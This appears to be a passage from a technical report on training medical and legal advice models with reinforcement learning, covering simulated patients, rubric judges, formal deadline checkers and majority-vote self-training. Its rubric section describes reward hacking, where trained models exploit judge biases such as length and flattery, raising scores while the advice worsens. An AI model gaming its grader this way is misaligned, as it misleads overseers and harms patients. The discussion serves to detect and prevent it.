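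AMIE's self-play produced example conversations for fine-tuning. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a later Google project, instead used reinforcement learning on whole consultations. It trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases, with another copy of the model playing the patient. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the doctor asks. The pill, lisinopril, is causing the swelling. Because the reward comes at the end of the consultation, a model can learn to ask early questions that make the later diagnosis possible.

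A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has access to the correct diagnosis and gives each consultation up to 3 points. The management plan is worth 1 point, the diagnosis 2/3, and communication, documentation, thoroughness of questioning and conversational style 1/3 each. The judge then subtracts up to 3 points for serious failures, such as recommending a treatment dangerous to the patient.

The table shows how often the model failed in 200 held-out cases with difficult patients, for example people who play down an emergency.

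| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended a contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Judged the case less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The first two improvements are large, but the last row matters most for a service that decides who should go to hospital. That row amounts to eight cases before training and nine after, too few to show a modest change in either direction. The penalty for underestimating urgency applied only in difficult cases of this kind, which made up about 2% of the training mix. A developer who cares most about triage would probably want many more of these cases in the mix.

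The training reward and these failure rates came from the same automated grading, and Liévin and colleagues report that the graders were biased in favour of the trained model. Their stronger evidence comes from clinicians who compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had produced which. Overall, the clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases. On the safety of the management plan, they preferred it in 42.3%, saw no difference in 54.6% and preferred the original in 3.1%. However, these patients were also simulated, and Liévin and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the skills carry over to real care.

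Developers can base the simulation on real records so that it depends less on what a model invents. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a patient simulator based on de-identified cases. The tenant service could similarly use closed case files. A simulated tenant might say that the landlord "gave me notice" and mention only when asked that the notice was taped to the door. This would train the model to ask how the notice arrived, but a lawyer would still have to supply the legal consequence for each jurisdiction.

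### Written rubrics and judge models

Developers can also reward answers with a rubric and a judge model without simulating a conversation. An expert writes the criteria for a question and gives each one a weight, and the judge checks every attempt against them. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the usual reward for a rubric with only positive weights is

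*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The expert writes the rubric once, and the judge can apply it as often as training requires. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training lasted 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers to each, for a total of 153,600 graded answers. Having lawyers grade them at about $16 each, the price of a lawyer's judgement in *JudgmentBench*, would have cost around $2.5 million.

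A developer can save more by having a model write the rubrics, but the rubrics are somewhat worse. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a benchmark that found a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics. It also describes a compromise called ClinAlign, which condenses rubrics refined by clinicians into general principles that a developer can reuse for new questions.

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to give answers that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are good advice. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. When the model answers a question several times, an answer that happens to exploit a bias scores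 slightly higher, and training makes similar answers more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the score can keep rising while the advice gets worse.

A developer can look for this by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the two judges' scores every 20 training steps to see whether they diverge. A constant bias in either judge would shift its scores by the same amount throughout training, so it could not cause a growing gap. The second judge may also have blind spots, which matters too when a developer uses judge models to audit a service.

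Replacing the judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model could win when judges used a rubric but lose when judges of the same class compared the answers without one. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised long-windedness, irrelevance and factual errors.

The medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are the clearest warning for advice services. Training raised a small model's score on the kind of rubric it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. A model graded the answers on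 both measures, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model.

Length alone did not explain the fall, since shortening the answers by 42% did not make them meet the physicians' criteria any better. Much of the problem came from adding up the points. Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby gives 10 points for an urgent referral and 2 points for each of eight smaller items. An answer with the referral and two smaller items (the baby's age and where to go) earns 14 points. An answer with all eight smaller items but no referral earns 16, so training favours it even though leaving out the referral could kill the baby.

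The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and awards their points only if all of them are met. If the referral, the baby's age and where to go form one group worth 14 points, and the other six items form another worth 12, the first answer still earns 14 but the second earns only 12. ProRubric also lets the judge cancel a group's points for a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A developer who sees only the rubric score would not know that training had made the answers less appropriate.

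Rubrics suit long answers for which experts can say in advance what a competent adviser would cover. For a tenant considering a settlement, a lawyer could require the answer to compare the offer with the likely result in court, include legal costs and mention when the offer expires. The judge model can check that the answer includes all of this, but it can't reliably check whether the estimate of the likely result is sound, or whether this tenant would prefer certainty to a chance of more money.

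### Formal rule-checking in law

Legal deadlines leave less room for subjective judgment. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose using a formal checker's verdict as the reward. A language model first translates a statute into a program. The programming language adds obligations, permissions, prohibitions and date arithmetic to Catala, which other researchers designed for statutes that state a general rule and then exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If none applies, it follows the general rule. If two apply, it returns an error that signals a possible ambiguity in the law.

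A small program called the verification kernel then checks the translation without using a language model. It checks that each operation receives the right kind of input, that every case has a result, and that certain constraints hold, such as a deadline never falling before the event that triggers it. It checks each constraint by having a solver look for a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the constraint holds for every possible input.

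A translation gets full credit if it passes the kernel's type check and a set of test cases, partial credit if it passes only the type check, and no credit if it fails the type check. The test cases come from legal commentaries and worked examples. Experts write the first translations and correct the translations that are hardest for the model, but they don't have to grade each attempt. The model learns to translate rules this way, and would need further training to advise people about them.

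Heydari and Leowald use German deadlines as an example. Under the German Civil Code, a one-month period for replying to a letter starts the day after the letter arrives and ends on the day of the next month with the same number as the day of arrival. If that day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. A faulty translation might correctly start counting on the day after arrival, but then add a month to that day and treat the result as the last day.

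| Letter arrives | Correct deadline | Faulty program's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 11 March 2026 | Saturday 11 April, moved to Monday 13 April | Sunday 12 April, moved to Monday 13 April |
| Tuesday 10 March 2026 | Friday 10 April | Saturday 11 April, moved to Monday 13 April |

The first row would make a natural test case because it illustrates the weekend rule, and the faulty program passes it. The program also satisfies the two constraints that Heydari and Leowald propose for deadlines: the result is never before the triggering event, and moving it to a working day never makes it earlier. If the tests contain no ordinary weekday, the translation passes every test. The program would then tell someone whose letter arrived on 10 March to reply by 13 April, three days too late.

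Heydari and Leowald call this problem the specification gap: the kernel can prove that a result follows from the program, but not that the program states the law correctly. They suggest generating many test inputs automatically and having lawyers review the code beside the statute. Generated inputs can reveal crashes and broken constraints, but someone must still know the right date for each one. The lawyers' review seems more likely to catch this error. They also propose translating the program back into ordinary language and comparing it with the statute, but this comparison changes only the size of the reward, while the kernel's verdict determines whether it is positive or negative. Their description of the kernel as a "perfect reward signal" is therefore too strong.

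Another objection is that most interesting legal questions depend on words without sharp boundaries, a property legal philosophers call open texture. H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but perhaps not toy cars or bicycles. If most legal questions depend on such words, a formal checker can handle only trivial ones.

Heydari and Leowald respond with two levels of guarantee. For deadlines, taxes and other calculations, the kernel proves that the result follows from the formalised rules. For questions of judgement, it guarantees only that the argument covers every required factor in the right order and that each step follows from the last. Under one American constitutional test, for example, the kernel can confirm that the model considered all five factors, but the model decides whether an activity is "economic in nature". Heydari and Leowald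 add that court decisions gradually settle such questions, which allows the checker to cover more of the law.

The first guarantee is valuable for the tenant service once a lawyer has verified the translation. The second has much the same weakness as a rubric, since a model can address every factor and still weigh them badly. Courts can also reopen questions that seemed settled. In a case that Heydari and Leowald cite, an American appeals court relied on precedent to decide that a dredge was not a vessel, and the Supreme Court reversed it.

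Heydari and Leowald report no model trained in this way. They present their proposal as theory and say they have not yet benchmarked it. The closest evidence they offer on the translation step is that GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still encode the wrong rule. Researchers who have trained legal models by reinforcement learning have used more conventional rewards. In *LegalΔ*, for instance, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) used no labelled preferences but, like Zhou and colleagues, still rewarded their model for matching known correct answers.

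### Matching signals to tasks

A service will usually need more than one of these signals, because one conversation can involve several tasks. The patient service might use simulated patients to train the model to ask about a child's weight and other medicines, and a program to check the dose it then recommends.

| Task | Suitable signal | Expert work in advance | What can escape the check |
|---|---|---|---|
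| Looking up current guidance | Retrieved evidence | Choosing documents and removing superseded ones | A document that doesn't apply to this person |
| Dose calculation | A program that recalculates the dose from a retrieved guideline | Approving the guideline and the program | A wrong weight, or an illness that nobody asked about |
| Triage | Simulated patients with a known minimum urgency | Checking the cases and setting the urgency | Real patients who describe an emergency differently |
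| Deadline calculation | A formal rule-checker | Verifying the translation and writing varied test dates | A wrong arrival date or jurisdiction, or an error that the tests miss |
| Advice on settlement | A rubric applied by a judge model | Writing the criteria and grouping those that must hold together | A poor estimate of the likely result, or the client's own priorities |

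## Testing whether self-training will correct errors or entrench them

Before training a model on its own judgements, a developer needs to know whether the training will correct the model's errors or entrench them. Researchers have studied this most closely for majority-vote training. He and colleagues argue that it only makes a model more confident in the answers it already favours. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that wrong labels largely cancel out when a model trains on many questions at once. Under either explanation, this training is unlikely to remove an error that the model makes in the same way on many questions. Such errors are probably common in medical and legal advice.

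### Sharpening what the model already believes

Suppose a model gives the old advice about peanut in 60% of its attempts and the current advice in the other 40%. Majority-vote training rewards the old advice, which then wins the next vote by a larger margin. He and colleagues calculate how far each round could shift the model. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. Fully optimising the reward under that penalty multiplies the probability of each attempt that gives the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 1, the old advice goes from 60% to 80% after one round and to 92% after two.

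In practice, each round of training moves the model only part of the way toward always giving the majority answer. But He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more frequent, the model will end up giving that answer every time. This sharpening is useful when the majority is right, because it removes the remaining wrong answers.

They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the model's confidence as the reward instead of a vote. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its original answer and became more confident in it.

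The majority answer can change during training if two answers start close together. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions and found that chance in the first few votes can decide which of the two leading options wins. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the time. But the outcome soon became permanent. On 1,792 questions where training continued after one option had reached a probability of 95%, no other option overtook it. Their method can also predict before training which questions have an outcome that is not yet settled, which might help a developer decide where to buy expert labels.

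He and colleagues picked 32 mathematics problems on which almost all of the model's majority answers were wrong, and trained the model on those answers. Its scores on two other sets of competition problems still rose, which sharpening one question at a time can't explain.

### How wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues attribute such results to all questions sharing the same weights. At each step, the training algorithm computes a weight change for each question in a batch, then applies the sum of these changes. In the three models the researchers checked, with batches of at least 64 questions, a question's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in its answers. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority label, but the researchers estimated that the combined change made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

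To measure the damage from wrong labels, they compare the total change under majority-vote labels with the total change under correct labels. Part of the difference lies along the correct direction and only makes the step longer or shorter. The rest is at right angles to it. Misdirection, *R*, is the length of this sideways part divided by the length of the correct-label change:

*R*² = ε · *k*² · [1 + (ε*B* − 1) · ρₑ] / [1 + (*B* − 1) · ρ]

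- *B* is the number of questions in the batch.
- ε is the share of those questions with a wrong majority label.
- *k* is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label, divided by the typical size of the change that one correct label calls for.
- ρₑ is the average alignment between the sideways errors of different questions. It is 0 if they point in unrelated directions and 1 if they are identical.
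- ρ is the same average for the changes that correct labels call for.

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. Correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch their total grows in proportion to the number of questions. When errors are unrelated, adding questions therefore brings *R* towards zero, however many labels are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, their total grows as fast as that of the correct labels, and *R* approaches ε · *k* · √(ρₑ/ρ) instead.

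The table shows the misdirection when 30% of labels are wrong, errors and correct signals are the same size (*k* = 1), and ρ is 0.022.

| Questions in the batch | *R* with unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | *R* with shared errors (ρₑ = 0.045) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.43 |

These values of ρ and ρₑ are realistic, but they come from two different models, so the table is only an illustration. If the forward part of the step keeps its full length, an *R* of 0.45 turns the step by about 24 degrees. Most of the step still points the right way, so average accuracy could rise while the shared error becomes more entrenched.

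### What the measurements found

Wilson and colleagues measured these changes in five models working on mathematics problems. They compared the directions of the changes using the cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Even two sets of correct labels from different questions do not give a cosine of 1, so they used the agreement between two such sets as a benchmark. They then estimated what the cosine between the majority-vote and correct-label changes would be with unlimited questions.

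| Model | Correct labels against correct labels | Majority vote against correct labels | Estimate for unlimited questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

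Sampling error can raise an estimated cosine above 1, the maximum for a true cosine. In all five models, the results are consistent with majority votes moving the weights in the same direction as correct labels. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment between errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

The researchers also deliberately corrupted correct labels and found that the number of wrong labels mattered much less than whether they followed a common pattern. When they reversed 20% of the labels at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, it fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by this rule, it fell to −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from correct answers.

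This is good evidence about individual training steps, but it doesn't show that a whole training run is safe. Twenty steps of training on votes raised Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on a mathematics test from 74.7% to 77.2%, while 20 steps of training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues completed training runs on only this model, and the runs were short.

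### Why advice is probably the harder case

Many mistakes in advice recur across questions, whereas mistakes in mathematics are often specific to one problem, such as a dropped minus sign. A model that learned an old allergy guideline will repeat it to every parent who asks. If it learned mostly from the law of one large jurisdiction, it may give that jurisdiction's notice period to tenants everywhere. If its medical texts reflect the under-treatment of pain in some groups of patients, it may recommend too little treatment for all patients in those groups. In each case, the majority vote would reward the same mistake on many questions, and those rewards would probably push the weights in the same direction.

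This is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues tested only mathematics. But they predict that self-generated labels will do worse in fields with widely shared misconceptions.

A shared error could also be too narrow to affect the overall misdirection much. If an outdated guideline affects 1% of the training questions, and the other values match the example above, *R* approaches only about 0.014. A developer who measured the whole batch would see nothing wrong, even though nearly every label about that guideline was false.

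The most direct medical evidence comes from *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which applied majority-vote training to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. The average accuracy of single attempts rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. However, the paper's training curves show that the model's answers became much less varied and majority-vote accuracy did not improve.

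To test whether the problem was specific to medicine, they trained a model on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but when the same problems had four answer options, it rose at first and then collapsed. With four options, the wrong attempts no longer scattered, which removed the "lucky hit" that had protected training on AIME. The share of correct rewards exceeded the share of correct majority labels by 24.6 percentage points with free-form answers, but by only 0.1 points with four options.

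This experiment shows the danger of having few possible answers, but it does not show whether medical errors tend to lean the same way. Advice may suffer from both problems, since many conversations involve a choice between a few options, such as going to hospital or waiting.

Fan and colleagues then replaced the vote with PROSE, which uses the judge model Med-PRM to score each step of an attempt and takes the lowest score as the reward. Average accuracy reached 74.0%, although Med-PRM was itself trained using an answer key. When they instead used the average step score as the reward on one of the datasets, the reward came close to its maximum, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below that of the untrained model.

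### Collapse in long runs

Majority-vote training often helps at first and then does harm. He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a model trained on correct answers, but later its attempts agreed more and more while its accuracy fell. Adjusting the settings only delayed this decline, and even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In extreme cases, a collapsed model gives the same answer to every question.

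The number of training questions made a large difference. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race between learning about individual questions and learning a habit that affects them all, such as a preference for short answers. With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle on its own answer. The shared habit gets a push from every question. A small bias towards one answer can therefore grow until it overrides the differences between questions. In a simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

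*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · *G*)

*N* is the number of training questions, δ is the size of the initial random bias, and λ is the coupling, meaning how strongly the shared habit affects each question. *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the critical number of questions to about a quarter. In Ding's simulations, the critical number was 5,750 with the weakest coupling and 60 with a coupling eight times as strong.

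For an advice service, the shared habit might be telling everyone to see a professional. If the model gave that answer often enough, it would win almost any vote, even though it would be useless to a tenant who has to reply by Friday.

Ding also trained a small network to compare two sums. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared direction, and it collapsed again when he put one back. But predictions made from the network before training were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and Ding did not test pretrained language models. The formula helps explain the danger, but a developer can't use it to work out how many questions are safe. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues from theory that majority votes and shared weights inevitably lead to a single answer for every question. The stable runs with small datasets suggest that this can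 at least take a long time.

Self-training is especially likely to entrench errors in weak models. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 58.2% to 73.6%, but lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 23.4% to zero. Harder training questions made the small model's results worse, which fits the finding in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Starting with easy questions and ignoring those on which no two attempts agreed raised the small model's score to 32.8%. A large model may be similarly vulnerable when it answers questions about a town's eviction rules, if it has barely seen those rules.

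A rising vote share (the proportion of attempts that give the most common answer) and less varied answers can be early signs of collapse, but neither is enough alone. When Wilson and colleagues trained a model on correct answers, the average vote share still rose from 38% to 55%, while the most common answer's accuracy stayed at around a third. In the free-form experiment by Fan and colleagues, answers could become less varied while accuracy improved. The clearest warning is a rising vote share with flat or falling accuracy on expert-labelled cases.

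*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang et al., 2026) describes an early period in training when only a minority of attempts still give the correct answer. After that period, training can rarely correct a wrong majority. Checks therefore need to start within the first few training steps, or their warning may come too late.

### A test to run before training

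These findings suggest a test that a service could run before committing to self-training. The proposed test, which is not an established procedure, starts with the shared errors that experts already suspect.

For each suspected error, an expert writes a probe set, a group of questions with short answers settled in advance. Because the answers are short, a program can score thousands of attempts without using more expert time. The patient service could ask about recently changed guidelines, wording the questions as many different parents would. The tenant service could pose the same notice problem in each of its ten jurisdictions to see whether the model applies one rule everywhere. A clinician could look for under-treatment by writing pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex or ethnicity. A program can flag the pairs that receive different recommendations, and the clinician then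 judges whether the difference is justified.

The results before training help predict its effect. If the model gives the old peanut advice in 70% of attempts, sharpening will probably entrench it. The developer should leave the peanut questions out of the training or supply the current guideline. If the old advice appears in only 20% of attempts, sharpening should make it rarer. If the old advice becomes more common anyway, training on other questions is probably reinforcing it.

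A developer with access to the weights can also measure ρₑ directly by comparing the changes that training on majority labels and training on correct labels would produce. Wilson and colleagues used between 151 and 636 questions per model for this. For advice, measuring each topic separately would be better, since an average across topics could hide the effect of one outdated guideline.

The developer should next do a short training run that draws on the full set of training questions, because a trial with 32 questions might stay stable even if the real run would collapse. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals. Experts then grade the original and trained models' answers to the same randomly chosen questions, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Neither model should have trained on these questions. Each question requires two grades, so the patient service could compare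 the models on 200 questions with its monthly budget of 400 grades, and the tenant service could compare them on 75 with its budget of 150.

Corrected answers and newly wrong ones should be counted separately. In competition mathematics, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that training reinforced the initial majority's correct solutions for some problems but lost them for others. Suppose training corrects 12 of the patient service's 200 answers and makes 4 correct ones wrong. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. One of the four newly wrong answers might also be dangerous enough to outweigh all the improvements. A sample of this size can also easily miss a narrow error, since a mistake that affects 1% of questions would appear only about twice.

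He and colleagues propose a different test for choosing between base models. They train each model on majority-vote rewards and count the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Among seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from later training on correct answers. Checking whether a reward is accurate requires correct labels, although He and colleagues say that their measure needs none.

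The developer should fix the stopping rules before the run, when there is no promising result to defend.

| What to check | When to stop |
|---|---|
| Probe sets | A known error becomes clearly more common in any set, even if average accuracy rises |
| Short-answer cases labelled by experts | Accuracy falls, or stays flat at two checks in a row while the vote share rises |
| Answers to unrelated questions | They become more alike, for example because nearly all of them end in the same referral |
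| Number of training steps | The full run reaches the length that the short run tested |

If a check fails, the developer goes back to the last saved weights that passed. Choosing a version by its results on the labelled cases makes those results overstate the improvement, because some of it is luck. The final measurement therefore needs a sealed test set of expert-labelled cases that are never used to train the model or choose a version.

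## Deciding which cases experts should label

Developers must divide expert time among three uses. Experts label training cases to correct errors in the cheaper signals, label a sealed test set, and grade an audit sample of answers drawn at random from real use each month. Only the training labels improve the model directly, so a developer with few labels will be tempted to train on the test and audit cases as well.

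### Keeping test cases out of training

A model's score on a case it trained on shows very little, because the model may answer that case correctly and still fail the next patient with the same problem. In majority-vote training, seeing the question without an expert's label can be enough to make the score unreliable. A service that takes training questions from its own logs must therefore first remove every sealed or audited conversation, along with follow-up questions from the same person and near-copies from other people. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend splitting *JudgmentBench* by whole task when training a model on it, because different answers to one task have too much in common.

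There is reason to keep the audit sample out of training, even though the service draws a new one every month. Old audit questions remain useful as long as no model has trained on them. The service can test each new version on last spring's questions and see whether any safe answer has become dangerous. If audits fed training, staff would also have a reason to fill the sample with instructive cases, and it would stop being random.

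When an audit finds a dangerous answer, the service can still correct the guideline document that the model reads and have clinicians label new questions on the same topic for training. Only the audited conversation has to stay out of the training data.

### Buying labels where the vote misleads most

Active learning means choosing which cases to label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to majority-vote training in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. Their method, CARE, obtains true labels for a fifth of the questions and tries to pick those where training on the majority vote would do the most harm.

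The model attempts each question eight times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight, divided by their standard deviation, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If *A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i* under the true label and *Ã*ᵢ its advantage under the majority label, the damage from using the majority label is

gap = √( Σ (*A*ᵢ − *Ã*ᵢ)² )

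The table applies this formula to the question of when to introduce peanut.

| Eight attempts | Gap |
|---|---|
| 5 current advice, 3 old advice | 0 |
| 7 old advice, 1 current advice | 5.66 |
| 5 old advice, 2 current advice, 1 another wrong answer | 5.28 |
| 6 old advice, 2 another wrong answer | 2.83 |
| 8 old advice | 0 |

In the first row the majority answer is correct, so a true label would change nothing. The gap is largest in the second row, where training on the majority vote would make the only correct attempt less likely.

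Calculating the gap requires the expert label, so CARE predicts it beforehand with two small classifiers. They use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its attempts and how the attempts are split between answers. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is correct. CARE trains on the majority answer for the quarter of questions where it looks most reliable (a tenth for the smallest model). For the remaining questions, the second classifier estimates how many of the minority attempts are correct, which gives an expected gap. CARE sends the questions with the largest expected gaps to experts for labeling and discards the others.

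The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random fifth, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels for the fifth with the most varied answers, votes for the rest | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
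| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for everything | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

With the largest model, CARE beat random choice by 8.1 points and came within a point of full labelling. But random labels did no better than no labels at all, which suggests that something besides the choice of cases contributed to CARE's lead. The random method kept every wrong majority label in the other four fifths of the data, and its training collapsed, whereas CARE discarded most of the doubtful questions. When Wang and colleagues trained the rival methods only on the labels they had bought, all of them improved, although CARE still beat most. A service that can't predict the gap could therefore get part of the benefit just by not training on doubtful votes.

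The method also needs more labels than a small service has. A fifth of the 17,398 training questions is about 3,480 labels, nearly nine months of the patient service's entire labeling budget. CARE also requests labels during training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it made about 7,000 requests in 22 hours, or one every 11 seconds. An answer key can supply labels at that rate but a clinician can't, so the service would have to choose a month's cases at once, using predictions that become less accurate as the model changes.

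Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and logic puzzles, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most advice has no short answer to take a majority vote on, so a service is more likely to combine expert labels with a judge model's scores. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) found that true labels for part of the data made training on such scores more stable, again in mathematics.

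### Errors the model is sure about

The last row of the peanut table is the most worrying for an advice service, because a parent who asks that question will get the wrong advice every time. All eight attempts give the old advice, yet the gap is zero, so even a perfect prediction of the gap would never select the question. The formula is correct that the question is no use for this kind of training, because when every attempt is wrong, all of them earn the same reward and there is no better attempt to reinforce.

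CARE's classifiers are also unlikely to detect such errors later. CARE trains them on the expert labels it collects, and it doesn't collect labels for questions that the first classifier rates as reliable, even if the majority answer is wrong.

The service should choose some cases for experts to label without using the model's confidence. It should pick some of these at random from all questions, so that every kind of error has a chance to appear. Clinicians should also list the topics where a wrong answer could do the most harm, such as children's doses or chest pain, so that the service can draw extra questions at random from those topics.

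Suppose the model has learned an outdated dosing rule that affects 1% of all questions but 10% of questions about children's medicines. A random sample of 25 questions would include at least one affected answer only 22% of the time, while 25 questions about children's medicines would include one 93% of the time. The severity-weighted sample works only if the clinicians suspect the right topic. If they don't, random sampling will probably still turn up the error eventually, because 25 questions a month for a year would include at least one affected answer 95% of the time.

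Published test results can suggest which cases experts should label. *InclusionMed* (2026) breaks down the scores of ten leading models on HealthBench Professional. The median score was 49.9 out of 100 in paediatrics and 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology. By task, it was 47.0 for medical calculation and 69.1 for communicating with patients. A service that answers parents' questions about children's doses therefore has reason to have experts label more of those questions. However, the scores come from clinicians' conversations, and patients ask different questions.

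When an expert finds a confident error, reinforcement learning won't correct it from the label alone. The developer can use a correct answer written by a clinician for supervised fine-tuning, or give the model the current guideline so that some of its attempts become correct.

### What expert labelling has taken

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), they wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Of these physicians, 186 also graded models' responses, giving 60,896 verdicts. HealthBench Professional is much smaller, with 525 cases.

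The HealthBench physicians' disagreement rate of 22.5% makes their agreement look stronger than it is, because 77% of all verdicts were that the response met the criterion, as Borgohain and Mariathas report. Two physicians who each gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked 3,000 of the gradings with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians scored 0.681 against one another. They disagreed most about whether a response had sought enough context (30.0% of cases) and about emergency referrals (25.8%), two of the most important judgements for the patient service.

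*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest legal counterpart, covering Chinese law with 649 cases and 12,337 criteria. Its annotators were legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed the national bar examination. Three of them independently wrote a model answer and a rubric for each case, and the team then merged the three rubrics into one. Each expert received between $44 and $74 per case, for a total of about $154,000 across 872 cases.

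The final collection leaves out at least a quarter of those cases. Chen and colleagues removed cases whose rubrics could not separate stronger models from weaker ones. That makes sense for ranking models, but a service should not remove such cases from its sealed test set, because it needs to keep questions that every model gets wrong.

Grading with a finished rubric is far cheaper than writing one. In *LexRubric*, grading cost about $1.50 per case for each expert, and writing the rubric cost roughly 30 to 50 times as much. Time spent in two other studies gives a similar ratio. *PLawBench* (2026), for which 39 legal experts wrote questions and reference answers, reports an average of three hours per case, 38 times as long as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took to score an answer. Hours are a better guide than prices because prices differ widely between studies. *PLawBench* reports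 a labour cost of just over 100 yuan (about $14) per question, far below what Chen and colleagues paid.

A small service therefore can't afford a full rubric for each of its cases. It can use published rubrics for training and save its experts for questions from its own users. Published cases are unsuitable for the sealed test set because the model may have seen them in pretraining.

### When experts disagree

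The first step is to measure how often experts disagree, which requires two of them to grade the same answer without seeing each other's verdicts. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, describes a procedure that a service could copy. Two annotators decided whether a report met each criterion without seeing each other's labels or any judge model's verdict. When they disagreed, a third annotator reread the relevant passages and decided. The first two annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.841, but they were PhD-level annotators checking research reports, and clinicians grading advice will probably agree less. The service should keep both original labels, because the final label alone doesn't show that the case was difficult.

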